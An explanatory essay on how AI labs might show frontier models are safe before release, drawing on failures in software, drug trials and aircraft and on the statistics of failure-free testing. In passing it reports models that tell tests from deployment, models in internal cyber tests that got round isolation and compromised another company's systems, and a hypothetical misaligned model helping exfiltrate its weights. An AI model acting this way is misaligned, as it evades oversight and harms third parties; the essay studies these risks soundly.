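# How an AI lab could show that a system is safe before anyone has used it

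## What would it mean to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it?

Pre-release safety assessment means judging whether the harm a new AI system may do is small enough to accept, before the company gives people access to it. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. These models write text and software, answer scientific questions and, once a developer connects them to tools, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. People in the field call the companies that build them labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

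Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders expect researchers to find a fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because a lab's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of the model.

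### From training to general release

A frontier model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, change during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, divides the development of such a system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the network processes billions or trillions of examples and learns patterns from them. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for the outputs they want, alternating between this and testing until the model meets their specification. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block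 harmful content, to make a system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that contains several models, while GPT-5 is a model. The last two stages are deployment and the monitoring that follows it.

Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, as programmers write ordinary software, so they learn much of what it does by testing it. The version they test may also differ from the one they release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that labs often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. A lab that tests such a version learns about the model's abilities but still has to find out how the released version behaves.

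Deployment means putting a system to work on real tasks, and it begins inside the lab. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI sets out different precautions for three periods: sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale during external deployment. During internal deployment, also called internal use, only the lab's own staff and automated processes can use the system. The lab may give it powers that no customer's chatbot has. Kwon and Casper give the examples of running code on company servers and modifying production systems.

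A lab can use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It then gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said that it did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. The legal study *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows for models that stay inside a company for their whole lifetime.

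Outsiders may also use a system before customers do. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. In November 2026 OpenAI began to host assessors on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations assigned to examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring.

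"Before anyone has used it" can therefore refer to several different moments, and the lab knows more at some of them than at others.

| Decision | Who has used the system by then | Record of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| To begin internal use | Developers and testers | None |
| To give selected outsiders access | Also the lab's staff and automated processes | The lab's own work only |
| To make a general release | Also selected partners, where the lab has any | The lab's work and the partners' |

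The stages overlap in practice, and a lab may skip the middle one. At all three stages, the lab lacks a record of use by the general public, with its variety of people and purposes.

### Safe for what, and how safe?

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, given the current values of their society. Every product carries some risk, but readers tend to take "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong. ISO and IEC therefore advise writers of standards to avoid using the word as an adjective where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

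On this definition, a claim that a model is safe is incomplete unless it states, among other things, what the model will be used for. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview acceptable for a few cybersecurity partners but not for general sale. Those judgements are consistent because the people with access and their likely purposes differ. A stated use also has to include what people will predictably do against the supplier's wishes, which ISO and IEC call reasonably foreseeable misuse. The list of such misuses is short for a helmet but very long for a general-purpose model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

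The other missing part is the level of risk. Without one, no evidence could count against the claim, because a lab could describe any harm that followed as part of the risk it had accepted. Older industries state their levels in numbers. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, that means at most one such failure a century on average. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

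Frontier labs mostly define their limits by what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

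That statement is precise enough about what Astra can do, but it leaves open how likely anyone is to do damage with it, how much damage, and how much would be too much. An aviation regulator can compare an estimated failure rate with one in a billion, but "sufficiently" gives no number to compare an estimate with. The labs have some excuse, since the probability of a cyberattack depends on attackers and defenders whom no developer controls. But Ziosi and colleagues are right that a test of ability cannot by itself measure risk. They also see a problem with the common alternative of asking only how much risk a new model adds to what already exists. If each lab takes its rivals' latest models as the baseline, every release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

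### Misuse, misalignment and error

A system can do harm in several ways, and evidence against one may be irrelevant to another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts these ways by who, if anyone, intends harm.

Misuse occurs when a user deliberately causes harm with the system's help, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. A lab that wants to rule this out needs to know whether the model has the dangerous ability and, if so, whether the safeguards would keep a determined person from using it. The lab's own experts can try to misuse the model on a harmless stand-in for the real crime. If they fail, that is some reason to think criminals would fail too. Shah and colleagues call this argument naive as it stands, because a criminal may try much harder than the experts did. They propose giving the experts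 an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them.

A model is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. Shah and colleagues use a slightly narrower definition, in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, though they interpret "knowingly" very broadly. Their example is a model that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. To show that a system is safe from misalignment, a lab needs evidence about what the model does when it has a choice. This evidence is harder to get because the model being tested can affect the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment.

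In an ordinary error, a system causes harm that nobody intended and that it did not predict. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Testing on realistic tasks works comparatively well against such failures, since nothing is trying to evade the test. Shah and colleagues expect errors to cause far fewer harms that hurt humanity as a whole than misuse or misalignment. That judgement does not cover smaller harms from flawed code or bad advice, which are familiar to people who use these systems.

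(They also describe structural risks, which arise from many people, organisations and AI systems acting on one another. No single system is at fault in these, so a lab could hardly exclude them by examining its own.)

Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a well-aligned system would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, because a model that does what people ask is also more useful to people who ask for terrible things. The two authors think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Until labs have such methods, they cannot use good results on misalignment as a substitute for results on misuse. The two risks can also combine, since a misaligned system might recruit a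 criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the lab.

### No fault found and no fault present

Whatever the source of harm, a lab that tests a system and finds nothing wrong has to decide how strong that evidence of safety is. Suppose a programmer writes a function to give the day of the week for any date, but forgets about leap years. She tests it on all 1,095 days of 2025, 2026 and 2027, and every answer is correct. The first wrong answer will come on 29 February 2028. Repeating the same tests would teach her nothing more, because the fault does not affect any of those dates.

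Now suppose she corrects the function, reads the code and confirms that the answer depends only on a date's place in the calendar's 400-year cycle. She then checks all 146,097 days of one cycle and again finds no fault. This time she has good reason to believe there is none, since any fault in the answers would have shown up. The extra tests give her that reason only because she knows from how the function works that checking one full cycle is a complete test.

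A test that finds no fault is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have caught one. This is hard to establish for frontier models because the possible inputs include any text a person might type and any situation a model with tools might encounter, and because researchers still poorly understand how the models work internally. A model that fails at a dangerous task may lack the ability, or its testers may have given it too few attempts or worse tools than later users will have.

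According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They had not established that the models would give such help, but the precaution was sensible because the possible harm was so large. The developers then had to show that the safeguards were strong enough, rather than that the models lacked the ability.

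### The evidence that a lab lacks

Field use avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to argue that the conditions resemble reality. Ordinary users bring their own tasks, mistakes and sometimes bad intentions, in numbers that no test team can match. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* therefore commits the company to testing systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory.

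The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Many tests are out of date or cover a narrow set of tasks, and some contain questions that were in the model's training data. The record of earlier models helps a little, but OpenAI regards lessons from them as useful but not definitive for later models.

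Field use provides the most direct evidence of safety, but a lab can get it only by exposing people to the risk it wants to measure. That may be acceptable for minor harms, since the lab can correct faults as users report them. It is not acceptable for the gravest harms, and Shah and colleagues conclude that developers cannot wait to see those happen before deciding how to prevent them. Even testing carries some danger. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that models in its internal cybersecurity tests got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems.

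Before general release, a lab has to rely on other kinds of evidence:

- Capability evaluations push a model to do its best, to find out whether it could do serious harm.
- Behavioural evaluations give a model a choice and record what it tends to do.
- In red-teaming, people or other AI systems attack a model or its safeguards on purpose in search of failures.
- Deployment simulation replays recorded conversations with an unreleased model, to forecast how it will behave in use.
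- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation, as opposed to its outputs.
- Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated specification.
- Staged internal use puts a system to work on the lab's own tasks, with access that widens by steps.
- Iterative deployment releases systems step by step, so that the use of each one teaches the lab something about the next.

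Other safety-critical industries use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as a standard to work towards.

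## What did field use reveal about software, drugs and aircraft that testing had missed?

Software, drugs and airliners all go through testing before people depend on them, and each field has decades of records of what happened afterwards. Those records are better evidence of how tests fail than of how often they fail, because investigators seldom study a test that gave the right answer.

### Software

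In the 1970s and 1980s IBM decided for itself how thoroughly to test an operating system before selling it, as no regulator set a standard. Customers then reported the failures that testing had missed. Edward Adams of IBM used such reports in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984) to estimate how often each fault caused trouble. Many of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

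Someone who tested such a program for a year would have roughly a one in 5,000 chance of encountering a given fault of this kind. If 10,000 customers ran the program for a year, they would encounter that fault about twice in total. Even on a single machine, a program with 1,000 such faults would fail about once every five years, and nearly every failure would have a new cause.

Adams studied which faults were worth repairing before they caused trouble, and found that most of the benefit came from removing a few frequent faults, which users find early in a program's life. After that, the typical user would do better to wait for a fault to cause trouble than to install every available fix, partly because fixes introduce new errors. Waiting is sensible when a failure wastes a few hours' work, but not when it can kill someone.

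Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with electron beams or X-rays. According to Feitelson, 11 were installed in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts six known massive overdoses that the machines gave between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed or seriously injured patients.

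AECL's earlier machines had hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from firing when the settings are unsafe. For the Therac-25, the company relied more on the computer and, according to Leveson's *Safeware*, decided not to duplicate all the existing interlocks. It also reused code from the earlier machines. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had already reduced them.

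One of the remaining errors depended on timing. If an operator mistyped the kind of treatment and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the program could miss the correction and fire a beam of the wrong strength. A tester who typed slowly and carefully would never see this error. Hospital staff who had entered hundreds of treatments typed much faster, and two patients in Tyler, Texas, died after overdoses caused by this error in 1986.

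The Therac-20, an earlier model, contained the same error, but *The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that its interlocks limited the consequences. Years of use had given AECL no good reason to trust the code by itself, because the clean record had been achieved with the code and the interlocks together, and nobody had worked out how much of it was due to each.

The accidents also show that nobody learns from field use until someone recognises a failure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the failure, but it modified its machines to fix a suspected fault and told users that the change had made them at least 100,000 times safer. It modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985, and that December the machine overdosed a woman. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until after investigators had understood later accidents.

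Leveson and Turner add that, unlike the Therac-25 accidents, most computer-related accidents don't involve coding errors. They come from gaps in the requirements, which describe what the software should do, or from conditions that its designers handled wrongly. Such mistakes are hard to find by testing because testers usually check a program against the same requirements, so they probably won't test a situation that nobody thought of when writing them.

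### Drugs

Medicine has much stricter rules. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States or Europe, regulators normally expect laboratory and animal tests, followed by three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 gives the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in some 300 to 3,000 patients. The company keeps collecting reports of harm after approval, because far more people may eventually take the drug than took it in the trials.

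These rules exist in large part because of thalidomide. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, when the law there did not require proof of safety. Very large doses did not kill laboratory rodents, so the drug looked exceptionally safe, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, it had caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in around 10,000 babies. A test for lethal doses in adult animals could not have revealed this harm. Even a test on pregnant animals might have missed it, because rats and mice later turned out to be much less sensitive to the drug than rabbits and monkeys.

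Nearly fifty years later, under much stricter rules, an experimental antibody called TGN1412 passed its animal tests and then gravely injured the first six people who received it. The German company TeGenero had designed it to activate T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface. The company chose monkeys for its safety tests because their version of the receptor seemed identical to the human one. The monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. The volunteers received a dose 500 times smaller, according to Attarwala's *TGN1412* (2010).

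In the trial, held in London on 13 March 2006, six healthy young men received the antibody and two received a placebo, with infusions ten minutes apart. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes what followed from the viewpoint of the doctors who took over the men's care. Within 90 minutes, all six men given the antibody had a violent inflammatory reaction, in which the immune system floods the body with signalling molecules called cytokines. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, but all six survived.

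Later laboratory work suggested an explanation. In humans, a kind of T cell that remembers past infections carries CD28 and releases large amounts of cytokines when TGN1412 binds to it. The corresponding cells in the species TeGenero used for safety tests don't carry the receptor. TeGenero had therefore applied its safety margin of 500 to a dose that was harmless to monkeys because their cells lacked this response.

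Attarwala points out two warnings that came before the trial: a moderate rise in cytokine levels in the treated monkeys, and a mention of a possible cytokine reaction in TeGenero's own brochure. Attarwala also notes that the company had done too few experiments on human cells. The short intervals between doses made things worse, because the first volunteer already had symptoms when the last one received his dose. CORDIS reported in *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* that a group of experts who investigated the trial recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and then waiting for any reaction to develop. Waiting could have spared five of the six men, though it would not have made the monkey tests better at predicting how people would react.

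TGN1412 failed in a trial, so a later stage of testing, not field use, revealed what earlier tests had missed. The same is true of fialuridine, a hepatitis B treatment that Attarwala also reviews. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human one, and a pilot study of 43 patients, lasting two or four weeks, showed no sign of liver damage. In the 13th week of the phase 2 trial, a patient suddenly fell ill and the researchers took every patient off the drug, but severe liver damage continued to appear. Five patients died, and two survived only because they received liver transplants. Researchers later gave the drug to infected woodchucks for longer and saw similar injuries from about the 12th week. The earlier tests had been too short to reveal a harm that takes about three months to appear.

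Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one new safety event over a median of 11.7 years. The 123 events included three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 other safety communications from the agency.

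Only three of the events were withdrawals from the market, and most of the others were warnings about a risk that doctors could then manage, so the finding doesn't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. But it does mean that regulators approved many drugs without knowing about a risk that they later thought serious enough to announce. One reason is the size of the trials. Most of those that decide an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, and a trial of 1,000 people will usually contain no case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Downing and colleagues also found more events among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its deadline. Hurried reviews may be the cause, but the association can't prove it.

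### Aircraft

Airliners have to meet the most demanding standard of the three. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new type before it carries passengers, but no manufacturer can test a system for long enough to confirm that it meets the one-in-a-billion limit. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes how engineers instead test individual parts and calculate the reliability of a system that contains spares. If a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, two such parts have a one in 100 million chance of both failing, provided they fail independently.

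That condition is hard to guarantee. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so if one bird hits an engine, another is more likely to hit the second engine. Testing each part also requires judgements about what to imitate. To see whether an engine can survive a bird strike, engineers run it at full power and fire a bird into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and experts still disagree about which species to use, how many birds to fire and how fast to fire them.

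The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its cabin expanded slightly on every flight as the aircraft climbed into thin air, and repeated stretching can crack metal, a process called fatigue. The rules mostly concerned how much pressure a cabin could take once. De Havilland's engineers believed that a cabin able to take double its working pressure would also survive years of ordinary flights. A fatigue test seemed to confirm this, since a section of fuselage lasted more than 16,000 pressure cycles. In January 1954, a Comet broke up near Elba after about 1,290 pressurised flights, and in April another broke up near Naples after about 900.

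The engineers had used the same section of fuselage for an earlier strength test, at about twice the working pressure. That load had stretched the metal slightly at the corners of the windows, where stress is greatest, and left it squeezed when the pressure came off. The squeezing slowed the growth of cracks, so the heavy load made the section last longer. The Comets that carried passengers had never taken such a load. After the accidents, investigators put a whole Comet from the airline's fleet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those it had made in service.

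The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that had been in service since 1968. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds using a procedure they already knew. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

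Boeing used a simulator to test how 737 MAX pilots would respond if MCAS, an automated flight control system, pushed the nose down when it shouldn't. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that could trigger this. In the real emergencies, the same failure also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to find the cause among several alarms. Their manuals did not describe MCAS. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly may have been reasonable for a single clear problem, but its tests gave no evidence about how crews would respond to several alarms at once.

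### Where does confidence in airliners come from?

Despite these accidents, modern airliners are extremely safe, and their record broadly matches what regulators calculate. John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, finds this puzzling. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he uses the term "march of nines" for the way each additional nine in a reliability figure, say from 99.99% to 99.999%, requires engineers to foresee events ten times rarer. At a billion hours, a tiny mismatch between tests and reality is enough to ruin the calculation. Downer argues that nobody could justify such figures with tests and models, and that the figures turn out to be right because they are really based on something else.

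By his account, the FAA looks at how earlier airliners have performed, checks that the changes in the new one will do no harm, and expects it to perform similarly. This works because manufacturers change their designs very slowly. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised to save weight and fuel, yet manufacturers adopted them only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for many hours a day, which reveals rare failures. Investigators then work hard to explain each failure, and their lessons stay useful because the next aircraft is so similar.

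Downer's example of a departure from this pattern is Concorde, a supersonic airliner with a new wing shape, new alloys and an unprecedented cruising altitude. It crashed only once in 27 years, but that record looked excellent mostly because Concorde flew so little. Downer notes that only 14 entered service and that they made about 50,000 flights in total, while the Boeing 737 made about 232 million over the same period. If the 737 had crashed as often per flight, it would have had more than 4,600 accidents. One crash is too few to establish a rate, so the true difference between the two aircraft may be much smaller or larger.

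Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant, two historians of technology, have more faith in engineering methods. They say that engineers seek what is useful and don't need philosophical certainty, and Constant observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer grants this for ordinary products, but replies that a system allowed only one failure in a billion hours leaves no room for the small errors that engineers can usually ignore. That seems right, but it limits his argument to systems that need such extreme reliability. If one failure in 10,000 hours is tolerable, good tests may be enough.

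Researchers also disagree about how slowly designs change. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composite materials as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is. His reply is a little too convenient, because no example could disprove a theory that counts every successful change as small. He has a better answer, which is that military aircraft had used composites for decades. But combat aircraft fly different patterns under different loads, so someone had to work out how far their record applied to airliners, presumably relying heavily on tests and calculations.

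Aircraft certification also draws on experience from service. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how designers study the accidents, incidents and maintenance problems of earlier models, and how the FAA can impose special conditions when service experience or new technology calls for them. Many of today's tests exist because something once went wrong. For example, once investigators of the Comet crashes knew what conditions to imitate, a water-tank test on the ground found the weakness that had brought down two aircraft.

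The 737 MAX is a difficult case for both sides. It had an approved design and half a century of service behind it, but the fatal flaw lay in one of the changes. Downer says that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but can never perfectly define a light modification. A long record helps only if someone correctly judges which parts of it still apply, and that judgement depends on analysis and tests. On balance, Downer has the better explanation of the billion-hour figure. Certification is still necessary because it catches the failures that engineers already understand and requires them to examine whatever is new.

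### Causes that recur

Four causes account for most of these failures.

- Some events are too rare, or take too long to develop, to appear in a test of practical size.
- A test may differ from real use in a respect that matters, as the monkeys differed from the volunteers.
- Conditions may change after the evidence comes in, as they did when AECL reused its code without the old interlocks.
- Designers may be wrong about what people will do.

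More testing of the same kind helps only with rare or slow harms. TeGenero could have given TGN1412 to a thousand more monkeys without learning what it would do to a person. De Havilland could have kept testing its strengthened section of fuselage without learning how the aircraft would hold up in service. Both companies had considered whether their test resembled reality, but they had checked the wrong feature. According to research by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that Downer cites, engineers who tested American ballistic missiles privately doubted how far their results applied to real launches, because they knew how many assumptions the tests relied on.

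Evidence from real use can also become outdated. Downer notes that when American infantry began to fight in Vietnam, the humid climate and changing discipline undermined much of the existing data on their rifles' reliability. People's habits are perhaps the hardest condition to hold constant, because the product itself can change them. The Therac-25's operators, for example, put patients in danger because they had become more skilled at using the machine.

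### Where AI models differ

Airliners of the same design can differ because factories make mistakes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, apparently because workers had failed to bolt it in place. Patients differ even more than aircraft do. Copies of an AI model, like copies of ordinary software, are identical. They have the same weights, so a lab can learn something about all the model's conversations from a failure in one, and a widely used model can gather the equivalent of years of service in a day. But its instructions, its tools and the random element in its answers still vary, so the lab may learn little from the model's record as a chatbot about how it will behave when it runs code on a company's servers.

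Identical copies also share their faults. An attacker who finds a way past one copy's safeguards can often use it on the rest, and a second copy is a poor check on the first because both may make the same mistake. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, explains that software failures always come from design faults rather than worn-out parts. He cites experiments in which even separately written programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two programs, as one might for two engines, would therefore underestimate how often both fail together, and the error is presumably larger for two copies of one model.

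Labs can update a model much faster than de Havilland could rebuild an aircraft. If users report a fault, a lab may be able to correct it within days in every copy it hosts. This speed is an advantage when harms are small or reversible. But Littlewood notes that attempts to fix software commonly introduce new faults, and each update makes the earlier record less relevant. Airliners fly for decades in almost the same form, while a lab may replace a model within months, before slow harms, or those that depend on people's habits, have had time to appear.

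The greatest difference is that new models have new abilities. No amount of safe use of a weaker model could have shown what people would do with Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Downer says predicting a new system's reliability requires good data on an earlier system and strong evidence that the two are substantially alike. He thinks airliners meet both conditions and nuclear reactors meet neither, because reactors are few and their designs vary widely. Frontier models have been used as much as any airliner, but their designers change them far more between versions. A lab can rely on an earlier model's record for what both models do in the same way, but it has to start with tests for the new abilities.

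## How much failure-free testing would be enough?

Suppose a lab tests a new model on n messages and finds no failures. The model may still have rare failures that the test missed. But if the messages are a fair sample of those users will send, the lab can put an upper limit on the failure rate.

Call the rate p. Each answer has a chance of 1 − p of being sound, so the chance that all n answers are sound is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean result would be very lucky. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

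(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. A single failure among the n answers would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

To show that a chatbot fails at most once in 10 million messages, a lab needs 30 million answers without a failure. A chatbot that failed at that rate would still fail about 100 times in a billion messages.

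| Answers without a failure | 95% upper limit on the rate | Failures per billion messages at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Most tests fall in the top row. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while the models in use process billions a day. The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the lab cannot learn that from a failure-free test of this size.

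### Miles and flight hours

Driverless cars raise the same problem. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over about 400 years, and about 96 people would die. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

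Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test-driving alone. Ten years later, most of the good evidence has come from field use. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had on the same routes. Those miles are all on mapped city roads, and there is much less data for any single city. Waymo (2026) calculates that a typical driver covering its 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 such crashes. Even a record of no such crashes there would prove little, since an average driver would have a 30% chance of matching it.

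Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. The limit of one failure in a billion hours is ten times looser, but by the rule of three, confirming it would still take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies.

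Butler and Finelli also asked whether programmers could save time by repairing each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. They took six programs from an earlier experiment, in which each repair had cut the failure rate by a roughly constant factor, and extended the trend. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a real example of these diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command-and-control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They attribute this to a pattern seen at IBM, where the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to show up first.

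A backup system does not remove the need for all this testing. Suppose that several versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together once in 10 billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in 10 million. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly take this as proof of independence. A lab also assumes independence if it multiplies a model's failure rate by that of the filter that checks its answers.

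Chatbots are easier to test than flight computers because a lab can give them inputs much faster than users will. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected length of the test would fall from over a million years to 16 days. A lab can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, so testing 30 million short answers is feasible. But if each test were an hour-long task, 10,000 copies would need about four months to complete 30 million of them.

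Someone must then decide which answers are failures. Looking back on two decades of cheaper computing in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that once huge test runs become feasible, the main doubts are about whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the judging of results. Nobody can read 30 million answers, so the judge will usually be another model. If it misses half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one sound answer in 1,000, people will have 30,000 false alarms to check.

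### How long will a clean record last?

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate, but a lab may care more about how long it can expect to go without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini addressed this in their 1993 paper using Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's initial beliefs as evidence arrives.

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If its failure rate is λ per hour, the chance that it survives another t hours is e^(−λt). The observer does not know λ, so she averages this chance over all possible values, giving more weight to those that make the clean record likely. If she began by treating every value of λ as equally plausible, the average works out as

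t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion of them. After a thousand hours without a failure, the odds of another thousand are even, and the odds of a million are about one in a thousand. By the same formula, a chatbot that has given 30 million answers without a failure has about a 3% chance of getting through the next billion messages without one.

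A tester can claim more from a failure-free test if she already had good reason to expect reliability, but then most of her confidence comes from that reason. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, she wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that she essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test starts.

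A good track record is one possible reason for confidence. If a method of development has succeeded in all n projects so far, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A lab that had built eight safe models could therefore be 90% confident that the ninth would be safe, provided it resembled the others. That is reassuring if the possible harms are minor, but a one in ten chance of catastrophe would be intolerable. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a track record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

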